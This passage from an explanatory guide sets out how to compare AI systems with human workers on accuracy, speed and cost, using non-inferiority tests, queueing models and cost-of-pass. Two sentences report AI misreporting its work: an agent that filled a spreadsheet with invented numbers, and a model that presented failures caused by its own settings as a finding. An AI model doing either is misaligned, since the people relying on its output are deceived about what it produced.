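In the last row, the AI system is almost certainly less accurate than the examiner, but the difference is too small to matter to an insurer that chose a 3-point margin.

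In a 1,240-claim test, the examiner's work takes 620 hours and costs $31,000, while the AI system's costs $1,240. Giving both the same claims can make the test cheaper. Its precision then depends on how often exactly one of them is right. If their errors are independent, this happens on 18% of claims, and the test still needs about 1,240 claims. If they tend to get the same claims wrong, so that exactly one is right on only 10%, about 690 claims are enough.

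The non-inferiority test needs more claims as the margin tightens, about 2,780 per side for a 2-point margin and 11,130 for a 1-point margin. An insurer can base the margin on what errors cost. A 3-point margin allows the AI system 13 errors per hundred claims instead of 10. The system saves $24 a claim, so even at that error rate the insurer saves money as long as an average error costs less than $800 (24/0.03). The insurer has to set the margin before seeing the results, because afterwards it could pick one just wide enough for the system to pass.

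### The MASAI mammography trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) in Sweden is a large example of a non-inferiority test. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or a procedure in which an AI system first scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on examinations scored 8 or higher.

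The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last round. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, set the margin at 20% more interval cancers than under standard reading, weighing missed cancers against radiologists' workload. They calculated that 100,000 women would give at least 80% power. They also planned an early safety check, when they could have stopped the trial if AI-supported reading had detected only 3 cancers per 1,000 women. It detected 6.1 per 1,000, and standard reading detected 5.1.

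*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final result. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below the limit of 1.20, so AI-supported reading passed, though it would have failed with a 10% margin. The p-value for a difference was 0.41, which alone would not have shown that the rates were equal.

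The trial needed so many women because missed cancers are rare. Its rates correspond to only about 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without. The margin would have allowed roughly one more missed cancer for every 2,800 women screened. Researchers can test statistically whether a procedure stays within that margin, but the test can't establish that the margin is acceptable.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, counted 61,248 readings with AI support and 109,692 without, a reduction of 44.2%. Radiologists with AI support detected 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the other group. Lång and colleagues did not time the readings in their safety analysis. Assuming a rate of 50 examinations an hour, they estimated that the reduction among the first 80,000 women would save one radiologist 4.6 months of work.

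MASAI is strong evidence for this procedure, but the trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine at one reading centre. Of the 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years of experience in breast imaging. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

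MASAI also doesn't show that AI alone matches radiologists, because radiologists made every decision to recall a woman for more tests. How well an AI system does alone doesn't predict how well people will do with its help. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors scored 76% on diagnostic cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

### Two reported ties in forecasting

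Metaculus's contests have become much closer since 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (two-sided p = 0.935).

For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals'. A 20-point deficit therefore means the bots gave the outcome about 41% when the professionals gave it 50%. The summer gap and its p-value imply a 95% interval of about 6 points either way. That rules out a gap as large as mid-2025's, but the professionals could still be 5 points ahead, the equivalent of 50% against 48%. The result would have shown a match if a 10-point margin had been chosen in advance, but would have been inconclusive with a 3-point margin.

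The result also depends on whether one compares teams or individuals. Four of the ten professionals ranked above every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. In the spring, the professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, while each question was open to the bots for an hour and a half. Metaculus picked its spring bot team using questions that the professionals did not answer. This was a good precaution, because choosing the ten best bots on the shared questions would have favoured bots that had been lucky.

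The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* relies more heavily on a non-significant result. Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute compared them with the AI system it ranked highest, from the company Cassi AI, and a one-sided test of the hypothesis that the two were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolated from them, which it says becomes less reliable over time. It planned to collect new human predictions in autumn 2026.

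Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work and so has a stake in the answer, disputes the claim. Its *Not So Fast* reports that language models have not equalled superforecasters in the firm's client work, though it concedes that the sample is small. New human forecasts would help, but the institute also needs to state the largest gap it would count as parity.

### Which people, and under what conditions

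A margin makes sense only once the evaluator has chosen whose accuracy to match. A 2025 position paper by Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines used in AI evaluations and found shortcomings in how researchers had designed and documented them. It includes a checklist for reporting who took part and under what conditions.

Suppose that examiners average 90% accuracy, the best of them reaches 96%, and the AI system scores 90%. The system matches the average examiner but is 6 points behind the best. An insurer deciding who should handle its ordinary claims needs to compare the system with the average of its present staff. Anyone claiming that the system is more accurate than every examiner needs to compare it with the best one, but the top scorer on a test may only have been lucky. If 20 examiners are all exactly 90% accurate and each decides 100 claims, the top scorer will get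 about 95 right by luck, so the evaluator has to test that person again on new claims.

The number of examiners matters as well as the number of claims. If one examiner decides all 1,240 claims, the result applies only to that examiner. If ten examiners share the claims and their true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 4 points, the 95% interval widens from 2.4 to about 3.4 points either way, so even an exact tie would fail a 3-point margin. With 40 examiners, the interval is about 2.7 points either way, and a tie would pass.

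Pay and tools also affect the human score. Paying examiners by the claim rewards haste, and examiners who can't look up the policy documents will do worse than they do at work. Tools increasingly include AI. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), hired professionals could use whatever software they liked, and 24.5% of their recorded workflows included AI tools. This baseline is realistic for an employer but would be misleading if the comparison is meant to be with unaided people.

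### Matching at a stated pace

People make more mistakes when they hurry. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off. They produce it in experiments by telling participants to be quick or careful, setting deadlines, or changing the rewards for speed and accuracy. Richard Heitz's 2014 review describes the trade-off in animals from insects to primates.

Wayne Wickelgren argued in 1977 that an ordinary reaction-time experiment gives only one point on the curve relating speed to accuracy, and that researchers learn much more by measuring accuracy at several speeds. His examples were mostly simple acts of perception and memory, where the trade-off occurs within about a second. The size of the effect in office work has to be measured in office work.

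At $50 an hour, the examiner's curve from the previous section becomes 100 − 300/*t*, where *t* is the number of minutes per claim. An examiner told to finish in 20 minutes is 85% accurate, and one given an hour is 95% accurate. The AI system at $1 a claim stays at 90%. The examiner's accuracy is within 3 points of the AI system's only if the examiner takes between about 23 and 43 minutes.

When accuracy is already high, a small further gain can take much more time. The examiner needs 50 minutes to reach 94% accuracy and 100 minutes to reach 97%. With a 3-point margin, these results would count as equal even though the second takes twice as long. An evaluator who plans to compare speed therefore needs to fix the human pace before testing for a match, or measure accuracy at several paces. Some researchers combine speed and accuracy into one score instead, but that score can't show that accuracy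 is matched.

### Unequal mistakes and easy tests

An examiner and an AI system can have the same error rate but cause very different amounts of harm. Suppose the examiner's ten mistakes in a hundred claims are mostly small payments that the insurer should have refused, while the AI system's ten include rejections of valid claims for house fires. Few insurers or customers would consider the two equally good. An insurer can set one margin for wrongly approved claims and a tighter one for wrongly rejected claims, and require the AI system to stay within both.

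Overall accuracy is particularly misleading when one answer is nearly always right. Fewer than 1% of the women in MASAI had a cancer that screening found or missed, so a reader who cleared everybody would have been right more than 99% of the time. Gommers and colleagues therefore reported two rates. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. They also compared the severity of the missed cancers and found 75 invasive interval cancers with AI support and 89 without, which gives no sign that AI support increased the number of serious misses.

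An easy test can also produce a meaningless match. If the insurer includes only routine claims and both sides get 99% right, a 3-point non-inferiority test needs only about 140 claims per side. But that margin allows the AI system an error rate of 4% against the examiner's 1%, or four times as many mistakes. If the insurer instead limited the AI system to 30% more errors than the examiner, the same proportion that the 3-point margin allowed at 90% accuracy, it would need about 13,600 routine claims per side. Adding harder claims is usually cheaper, and the insurer learns more about where the two differ.

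### Comparing only the tasks that both sides completed

Some studies find that AI and people differ in overall accuracy, and then compare their speed on the tasks both got right. Wang and colleagues did this with 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. Three professionals and four AI agent set-ups attempted each task, and a program checked the results. The agents' success rates were 32.5–49.5% lower than the professionals', but they took 88.3% less time on the tasks both completed successfully.

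This comparison leaves out the work that the agents couldn't do. The remaining tasks are likely to be those that suit software, such as cleaning a spreadsheet, so an employer can't use the figure to work out how long the agents would need to do the whole job properly. Dropping the failed tasks could make the agents' speed advantage look smaller, if people spend longest on those tasks, or larger, if agents work for hours before failing. Here it made little difference, since the agents took 88.6% less time across all tasks. But that figure includes time spent on wrong answers, some of which were quick because the agents cheated. One agent that could not read a set of scanned bills filled a spreadsheet with plausible numbers it had made up.

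The study's cost figures cover all tasks, including failures, so they don't compare cost at matched accuracy. On average, the professionals charged $24.79 per task, while OpenHands, an open-source agent, cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4, savings of 96.2% and 90.4%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the quality gap between them and the professionals is a poor guide to current agents. A better design would choose a type of task in advance, show that accuracy is matched across all tasks of that type, and only then compare time and cost.

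### Where to put the bar

When graders give partial credit, an AI system can score well without doing a single task acceptably. Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on its own employees' regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two top-scoring models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on rubrics that list what Epoch expects of human work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Neither model scored 100% on any task, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it.

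The same average would look like a pass if the bar were 60% of rubric items. Epoch's stricter bar makes sense because one mistake can make a whole piece of work unusable. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. An employer couldn't use that experiment even if it met 65% of the rubric items. High scores on single items don't guarantee acceptable work either, because small chances of error add up over many items, as they do over a chain of dependent steps.

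Employees' first drafts may also fall short of an employer's standard, so that standard is not a human baseline. To test for a match, Epoch would have to grade employees and models on the same tasks without telling the graders whose work they were marking. Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, so its finding that no task passed applies only to the remaining tasks.

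## Measuring speed and throughput

Once a test has shown that the examiner and the AI system are equally accurate, the insurer can compare their speed. The examiner works on a claim for 30 minutes and the AI system for 3, so the AI system is ten times as fast in working time. A customer may see a much larger or much smaller difference, because a claim also spends time waiting.

### Choosing the clock

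Working time is the time a person or an AI system spends on a task, and waiting time is the time the task spends in a queue or on hold. Latency, which businesses call turnaround, includes both. The earlier latencies of 30 minutes and 3 minutes hold only for a claim that arrives when nobody is working on another one.

Different statements about speed need different clocks:

| Statement | What to measure |
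|---|---|
| The AI system needs less time to do the work | Working time per task, including failed attempts |
| Customers get decisions sooner | Latency, from filing to final decision |
| The insurer can handle more claims | Throughput, at the required accuracy |
| Decisions arrive before a deadline | Share of tasks with a latency below the deadline |

An evaluator can calculate all of these by recording when each task arrives, when work on it starts and stops, and when somebody accepts the result. An experiment that hands people one task at a time measures only working time. The 88% time saving that Wang and colleagues found for AI agents is therefore in working time, and an employer can't assume that customers would see the same reduction.

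### Estimating task time from tokens

Evaluators can time an AI system with a stopwatch, but the result partly depends on how busy the provider's computers are that day. Artificial Analysis instead estimates times for AA-Briefcase, its test of 91 office tasks such as building financial models and preparing board presentations. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* defines the estimate as

time per task = output tokens / output speed + tool execution time

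Tools are programs that the model calls, for example to run code or inspect a file. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) applied this method to Claude Fable 5, which used about 139,000 output tokens per task, produced 91 tokens a second and spent 3.1 minutes on tools:

139,000 / 91 ≈ 1,527 seconds ≈ 25.5 minutes

25.5 + 3.1 ≈ 28.5 minutes

Claude Opus 4.8 took about 23 minutes per task, and GPT-5.5 on its "xhigh" reasoning setting took 11 minutes. Tools took up only about 12% of the time, so the differences came mostly from how much the models wrote and how fast. Slower models didn't always do better. According to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), MiniMax-M3 averaged about 25 minutes but finished 240 rating points behind Opus 4.8. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 now leads the test.

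Output speed can change while the model stays the same. At launch on June 18, Artificial Analysis reported that GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, took about 20 minutes per task. Six days later, it reported 16.3 minutes. Several companies can host such a model at different speeds, which may explain the change. If Fable 5 had produced tokens twice as fast, it would have taken about 16 minutes for the same work. Published times, like prices, therefore need a date and a provider.

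The formula also omits time spent waiting for a person's approval or for a provider's usage limit to reset. The AA-Briefcase figures include no human times, so they can't show how much faster the models are than people. Comparing 23 minutes with the several weeks that each simulated project covers would be misleading, because the 91 tasks come from only four projects. Accuracy isn't matched either. Fable 5 had the highest rating at launch, but it met every requirement on only 3% of tasks.

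### Why a busy examiner has a long queue

Suppose claims reach the insurer at random, at an average of 1.8 an hour, and the examiner can decide two an hour. The examiner is busy 90% of the time, yet claimants often have to wait. The examiner can't use a quiet morning to decide claims that will arrive in the afternoon, and when several arrive close together, they clear the backlog slowly because only 10% of their time is spare.

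The simplest model of this situation is the single-server queue, or M/M/1 queue. One worker takes tasks in order of arrival. Tasks arrive independently of one another at an average rate λ, and working times follow an exponential distribution, in which many tasks are short and a few are very long. If the worker can finish μ tasks an hour when busy, the average latency is

*W* = 1/(μ − λ)

For the examiner, μ is 2 and λ is 1.8, so the average turnaround *W* is 1/0.2 = 5 hours, of which 4.5 are waiting. For the AI system, μ is 20 and *W* is 1/18.2 hours, or about 3.3 minutes. The AI system works ten times as fast as the examiner, and this reduces the average turnaround by a factor of 91.

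The average number of claims in the office follows from Little's law, which Little and Graves (2008), in *Little's Law*, describe as linking the average number of items in a system to their average waiting time through the rate of arrival:

*L* = λ*W*

Here *L* includes the claim that the examiner is working on, and *W* is the whole latency. The examiner has 1.8 × 5 = 9 open claims on average, and the AI system has 0.1. The law holds however arrivals and working times vary, as long as the averages are stable. An insurer that has never timed a claim can get the average latency by dividing its number of open claims by the number that arrive per hour.

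Kingman's formula, which the mathematician John Kingman published in 1961, shows what makes the wait long:

average wait ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) × (*c*ₐ² + *c*ₛ²)/2 × τ

Here τ is the average working time. Rükgauer and Fabeck define the utilization ρ as the average working time divided by the average time between arrivals, which is 30/33.3 = 0.9 for the examiner. The coefficients *c*ₐ and *c*ₛ measure how irregular the arrivals and the working times are. Each is the standard deviation divided by the average, and both equal 1 in the M/M/1 queue. The examiner's average wait is therefore 9 × 1 × 30 = 270 minutes, as before.

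If every claim took exactly 30 minutes, *c*ₛ would be 0 and the wait would halve to 135 minutes. If a few very hard claims raised *c*ₛ to 2, the wait would rise to 675 minutes. The same rise in *c*ₛ would lengthen the AI system's average wait from 18 seconds to 45, because a system that is idle 91% of the time soon catches up after a hard claim.

The size of the AI system's advantage depends heavily on how many claims arrive:

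| Claims per hour | Examiner busy | Examiner's latency | AI system's latency | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 33 minutes | 3.0 minutes | 11 |
| 1 | 50% | 60 minutes | 3.2 minutes | 19 |
| 1.8 | 90% | 300 minutes | 3.3 minutes | 91 |
| 1.98 | 99% | 3,000 minutes | 3.3 minutes | 901 |

If claims arrive at a rate of two an hour or more, the examiner's queue grows without limit and there is no ratio to report. A vendor could choose a load that gives almost any ratio above ten, so the evaluator should use the insurer's actual load. These long-run averages assume that an examiner is at work whenever claims arrive, so they don't account for nights and weekends.

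Averages also don't show customers' longest waits. In this model, latency is exponentially distributed, so the examiner decides only 18% of claims within an hour of arrival, and 5% take more than 15 hours. The AI system decides 95% of claims within 10 minutes.

A real examiner with nine open files would probably hurry. An examiner who takes 20 minutes per claim can finish three an hour, which cuts average latency from 300 minutes to 50. On the speed-accuracy curve used earlier, working at that pace also lowers accuracy by five points, to 85%, so the comparison would no longer be at matched accuracy. The evaluator therefore has to measure accuracy under the same load as latency.

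Comparing one examiner with one copy of the AI system also exaggerates the difference for a large insurer. Suppose ten examiners share a queue that receives 18 claims an hour, and each claim goes to whoever is free first. Each examiner is still busy 90% of the time, but the average latency is only 50 minutes. One copy of the AI system, which can finish 20 claims an hour, would also be busy 90% of the time with this queue, and its average latency would be 30 minutes. The AI system's advantage is then less than twofold, compared with 91-fold before. A second copy would cut its latency to 3.8 minutes, about one-thirteenth of the examiners'.

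### A reviewer and Amdahl's law

Suppose a single AI copy again handles 1.8 claims an hour, but the insurer has one person review every decision. Each review takes an average of 10 minutes, with the same exponential variation as before. The reviewer can finish six claims an hour, so a claim spends an average of 1/(6 − 1.8) hours, or 14.3 minutes, at the review stage. Adding the AI system's 3.3 minutes gives a total of about 17.6 minutes. This is still about one-seventeenth of the examiner's 300 minutes, but the review stage now takes up about four-fifths of it.

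The reviewer also limits throughput. The AI system can decide 20 claims an hour, but the insurer can complete only six, however many copies of the system it runs. As arrivals approach that limit, the long queue comes back. At 5.4 claims an hour, the reviewer is busy 90% of the time and the average latency is about 104 minutes.

Gene Amdahl made a similar argument about computers in 1967: speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as the other parts allow. To apply it to the claims example, suppose that the examiner's decisions had needed the same review. Each claim then took 40 minutes of work, 30 by the examiner and 10 by the reviewer. With the AI system it takes 13, so the whole job is 3.1 times as fast even though one part of it is ten times as fast. Amdahl's law states this in general. If a share *f* of the original time becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor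 of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

With *f* = 0.75 and *s* = 10, the speedup is 1/0.325, or about 3.1. Even an AI system that decided claims instantly would leave the 10 minutes of review, so the speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − *f*) = 4.

The share *f* and the speedup *s* must both be measured in latency or both in working time. At 1.8 claims an hour, the examiner's stage took 300 of the 314 minutes of latency, or 95%, and the AI system shortens that stage by a factor of 91. Total latency therefore falls by a factor of 18, even though the speedup in working time cannot exceed 4. The law also applies within an AI system's own work. If Fable 5 had produced its tokens instantly on AA-Briefcase, the 3.1 minutes of tool time would have remained, so it could have been at most about nine times as fast. Experiments with a fixed duration limit how much AI research can speed up in the same way.

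### Running parallel copies

Extra copies raise throughput without shortening any single task. In *Telling Stories About Little's Law*, Marc Brooker (2018), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, reads *L* in Little's law (*L* = λ*W*) as concurrency, the average number of requests in progress at once. The earlier plan to re-decide 100,000 claims in 50 hours has a rate λ of 2,000 claims an hour and a time per claim *W* of 0.05 hours, so it needs 100 copies running all the time.

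The provider may not allow 100 copies to run at once. If each claim uses 25,000 tokens and the insurer's account has a limit of 500,000 tokens a minute, the insurer can process 20 claims a minute, or 1,200 an hour. That keeps only 60 copies busy, so the job takes 83 hours instead of 50.

Copies that share hardware can also slow one another down, but sharing may still be worthwhile. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe how OpenAI trained OpenAI Five, a system that learned the team video game Dota 2 mostly by playing against itself. They ran the training games at about half normal speed because their machines could then run slightly more than twice as many at once, and so finish more games per day. An evaluator who times one copy on an otherwise idle machine and multiplies by the number of copies would overstate throughput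 on shared hardware.

A gain in throughput does not bring an equal gain in speed either. Berner and colleagues found that using eight times as much data for each training update, and eight times the computing power, made the early part of training only about 2.5 times as fast. Reaching the same skill therefore took about 3.2 times as much computation in total. A training run with the larger updates reached superhuman play in two months, and they estimated that the smaller updates would have taken at least five months. They also suspected that large updates would help more later in training, when the system had harder things to learn.

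Some tasks have to happen in sequence. If ten claims arise from one accident and each settlement depends on the one before, the AI system needs 30 minutes for all ten, whether the insurer runs one copy of it or a thousand.

### Agent-hours and person-hours

The largest published example of parallel work on one problem is a mathematical proof. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that AI agents had proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce unbounded speeds in finite time, even when the fluid starts at rest and the force on it is smooth. The group that found the proof had roughly 10,000 agents working at once, and the proof came about 88 hours after the first agents were launched. Multiplying these figures gives 880,000 agent-hours.

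Agent-hours can't be converted directly into person-hours. An agent-hour is an hour in which one copy of a model runs, and nobody has measured how much human mathematics that replaces. It would therefore be wrong to equate 880,000 agent-hours with 880,000 person-hours, or 440 years of work at 2,000 hours a year. People had worked on the problem for decades without solving it, so there is no human solution time for comparison. Many agents may also have repeated one another's work or followed approaches that failed, so counting their hours measures only how much work the system attempted.

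Even as a count of agent-hours, 880,000 is rough, because OpenAI does not report that 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours. It moved agents over from other problems along the way and switched to a further trained version of the model when one became available. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI's mathematicians also directed the agents and used a separate AI tool to gather the best ideas from each group and pass them to other groups.

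Token counts are a more reliable measure of the computation. The agents used about 130 billion output tokens on Navier–Stokes. One agent producing 91 tokens a second, the speed measured for Fable 5, would need about 45 years to write that many. But the token count can't be converted into human effort either.

Elapsed time is the most useful figure for judging how soon such a system could deliver a result. The proof took 88 hours, and writing it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, took another 17, so a checked version took 105. Part of the work was sequential. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on a related problem, the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Starting with more agents might have shortened each stage, but work that used the Euler solution couldn't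 begin until that solution existed.

### Speed limits in games

Accuracy and speed are measured separately in insurance, but a real-time video game combines them into a single result, because a player can win by planning better or by acting faster. Researchers who wanted to compare how well AI systems and people plan have therefore slowed the AI systems down.

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays StarCraft II, a war game in which each player controls up to hundreds of units. They limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds, not counting duplicates. It took about 110 milliseconds to act on what it observed, and it had to choose in advance when to look again, on average 370 milliseconds later. Like a human player, it had to move a camera to see different parts of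 the map in full. They restricted AlphaStar because, in their view, StarCraft's designers had built the game around people's physical limits, and removing those limits would change the game. Under these conditions, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on the European server.

OpenAI Five, which beat the Dota 2 world champions 2–0 in April 2019, took 167 to 267 milliseconds to react to an unexpected event, with an average of 217. The game runs at 30 frames a second. The system received observations only every fourth frame and computed its response while the game ran for another four, so it acted five to eight frames after the event. In laboratory tests, people take about 250 milliseconds to react to something they see, and Berner and colleagues think people react more slowly during a game.

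OpenAI Five had an advantage over human players even when their reaction times were similar. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) cites the AI researcher Mike Cook's observation that an earlier version of the system interrupted spells and coordinated attacks in ways that seemed impossible for people, although its reaction time was about 200 milliseconds. The system received the health and attack strength of every visible unit at once, while a person has to click on each unit to see them. AI Impacts, in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, argues that actions per minute are also a poor measure of AlphaStar's advantage unless one considers how accurately it clicks, how it controls the camera and which actions matter in combat.

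Canaan and colleagues list seven ways a contest can be unfair, including differences in what each side sees, how it acts, how long it has practised, how much computation it uses and whether it gets tired. They conclude that a completely fair contest would require an AI system essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human. Most purposes don't require that much, since an evaluator needs to equalise only the factors that aren't being compared. Weightlifting can fairly reward strength, for example, but it would be unfair to give physically stronger players extra pieces in a chess match.

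StarCraft players disagree about whether speed is part of the skill. In the LessWrong discussion of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, a former semi-professional player argues that being good at the game means working out the right actions very quickly. On this view, slowing an AI system's decisions removes part of the skill. A limit on the number of actions is easier to defend, because it mostly restricts how fast the system can carry out its decisions rather than how fast it can make them.

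Speed limits can also change what a system learns. When Vinyals and colleagues trained versions of AlphaStar under different limits, both stricter and looser limits made it weaker. They suggest that the faster versions learned more about controlling individual units and less about varied strategies. The difference in performance between a slowed and an unslowed version can therefore reflect what each learned as well as how fast it acts. Testing one trained system at several speeds would keep its training the same, though it might play badly at speeds it had never practised.

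Slowing an AI system helps isolate the quality of its decisions when a study is about judgement and speed would otherwise determine the winner. But when users would benefit from the speed, slowing the system removes what the study should measure. Canaan and colleagues note that a high rate of action may look unfair in a game but be extremely desirable in real work. Delaying each of the AI system's insurance decisions by 27 minutes would make its pace look like the examiner's, but customers would wait longer for the same decisions.

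## Measuring cost per correct result

In the claims example, a correct decision costs $27.78 from the examiner and $1.11 from the AI system. These averages are easy to calculate for a batch of claims. It is harder to calculate the cost of one correct answer when the buyer can try again, and to decide which expenses to include.

### Deriving cost-of-pass

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, ask how much a buyer should expect to spend to get one correct answer to a particular problem by trying until an attempt succeeds. Let *C* be the average cost of an attempt and *R* the probability that it is correct. The buyer pays *C* for the first attempt. With probability 1 − *R* it fails, and the buyer is back at the start, facing the same expected cost *v*:

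*v* = *C* + (1 − *R*)*v*

Solving for *v* gives the cost-of-pass:

*v* = *C*/*R*

Dividing each price by the accuracy of 0.9 again gives $27.78 per correct result for the examiner and $1.11 for the AI system. The examiner costs 25 times as much per correct result, which matches the ratio of their prices because their accuracy is equal.

The derivation assumes that attempts are independent, so a failure doesn't change the next attempt's chance of success, and that the buyer can recognise a correct answer and so knows when to stop. A programmer with a good set of automatic tests roughly meets the second condition, but an insurer doesn't. Anyone who can tell that an approve-or-reject decision is wrong already knows the right one and has no reason to try again. For claims, $1.11 is therefore only the average cost per correct decision in a batch where 100 decisions cost $100 and 90 are right.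 The insurer can't pay that amount to be sure of a correct decision on a given claim.

### When retries repeat the same error

If the AI system always decides 90% of claims correctly and always gets the other 10% wrong, its average cost per correct decision over a batch is still $1.11. But a correct decision costs $1 on a claim from the larger group and has no finite cost on one from the smaller group, where *R* is zero. If the system is instead always right on 80% of claims and right half the time on the rest, the batch average is again $1.11, but the expected cost with retries is 0.8 × $1 + 0.2 × $2, or $1.20. The batch average equals the expected cost with retries only if the chance of success is the same on every claim.

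Overall accuracy can't distinguish these cases, so an evaluator has to run the system several times on each task. Erol and colleagues ran each model eight times per problem. Mercor, a company that hires experts to help train and test AI models, did the same for a set of difficult accounting tasks. According to Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp*, at least one model earned partial credit on more than 95% of the tasks, but on 58% of the tasks, no model produced a full solution in any run. A buyer who kept retrying that 58% with the same models would probably have spent a lot of money and received nothing usable.

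Checking also costs money. If each check costs *k*, the cost-of-pass becomes (*C* + *k*)/*R*. The reviewer from the previous section spends ten minutes on a claim, which costs $8.33 at $50 an hour. This raises the AI system's cost-of-pass from $1.11 to $10.37 and the examiner's from $27.78 to $37.04. The ratio between them falls from 25 to about 3.6, even if the reviewer never misses a mistake.

### Why accuracy has to be matched first

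An insurer that decided claims by tossing a coin would be right half the time at no cost. Its cost per correct decision would be zero, lower than that of either the examiner or the AI system.

Erol and colleagues demonstrated the problem by telling Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, to pick answers at random on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. A correct answer cost about $0.0002, while the best real entry in their comparison cost $8.07. They suggest excluding such guessers, requiring the same answer each time the options are shuffled, or charging for failed attempts. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) puts a dollar price on every error and every minute of waiting. If a wrong decision costs the insurer $100, for example, the coin costs $50 a claim, the examiner $35 and the AI system $11.

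Milder versions of the problem are more common. On the curve used earlier, the AI system is 67.5% accurate if the insurer spends only ten cents a claim. Each correct decision then costs 15 cents instead of $1.11, but the system makes more than three times as many mistakes. Cost per correct result tends to favour low spending because the last few points of accuracy are usually the most expensive. Mercor (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 cost about $32 per run on the accounting tasks and Muse Spark 1.1 about $5, yet their scores were within four percentage points of each other. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) reports a similar pattern in newer models. Extra reasoning raised the score of Claude Opus 5.5 by 14.6 points for about $0.90 more per attempt. Gemini 4 Argon, which had little room left to improve, gained 2.3 points for $1.30 more.

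Four extra points of accuracy may be worth another $27 to an accountant but not to a game developer. *Policy-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Effective Reasoning* (2026) warns that accuracy per dollar may be meaningful only when the methods compared are similarly accurate. Evaluators should therefore show that both sides' accuracy matches before calculating cost per correct result. If they can't, they should report each side's accuracy next to its cost.

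### Sending each problem to the cheapest producer

A buyer can choose a different producer for each problem. Erol and colleagues define a problem's frontier cost-of-pass as the lowest cost-of-pass among all available producers, including a human expert, and then average it over all problems. They assume the expert is always right, so the expert's cost-of-pass equals the expert's pay.

Suppose again that the AI system is always right on 90 claims in a hundred and always wrong on the other ten, and that a senior examiner, who charges $40 a claim, is right on all of them. The cheapest way to get every claim right is to send the 90 to the AI system for $90 and the other ten to the senior examiner for $400. The average is then $4.90 a claim, compared with $40 if the examiner decides them all. Most of the $4.90 is the examiner's pay, so making the AI system free would reduce the average only to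 $4.00. Teaching it to handle five of the ten difficult claims would reduce the average to $2.95.

The published results have the same structure. AIME is a mathematics contest for strong high-school students, with 30 problems a year across two exams. Erol and colleagues put the cost of an expert at up to $20 per problem. When OpenAI's o3-mini was available as well as the expert, the average cost fell to $2.03. One attempt by o3-mini cost about two cents, so nearly all of the $2.03 must be payment to experts for problems the model never solved, presumably three of the 30.

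The frontier is a lower limit on what a buyer would pay. Reaching it requires knowing in advance which producer is cheapest for each problem, or being able to recognise failures for free. An insurer that can't pick out the ten difficult claims won't get its average down to $4.90 without extra errors.

All of the models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, so its absolute costs are out of date, but its data on how costs changed are still useful. Between May 2024 and February 2025, the part of the frontier cost that was still falling halved about every 2.6 months on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and every 7.1 months on AIME. Majority voting never lowered the frontier cost.

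### What belongs on each side

Token prices are easy to look up, and so are hourly wages, but neither is the full cost of the work. Erol and colleagues count only tokens in their main results and list other items that a business might add, such as tool fees, checks, maintenance and a share of fixed costs. A fuller comparison would include:

| | AI system | People |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | Tokens (including reasoning that the user doesn't see), tools, experiments | Wages, software, materials |
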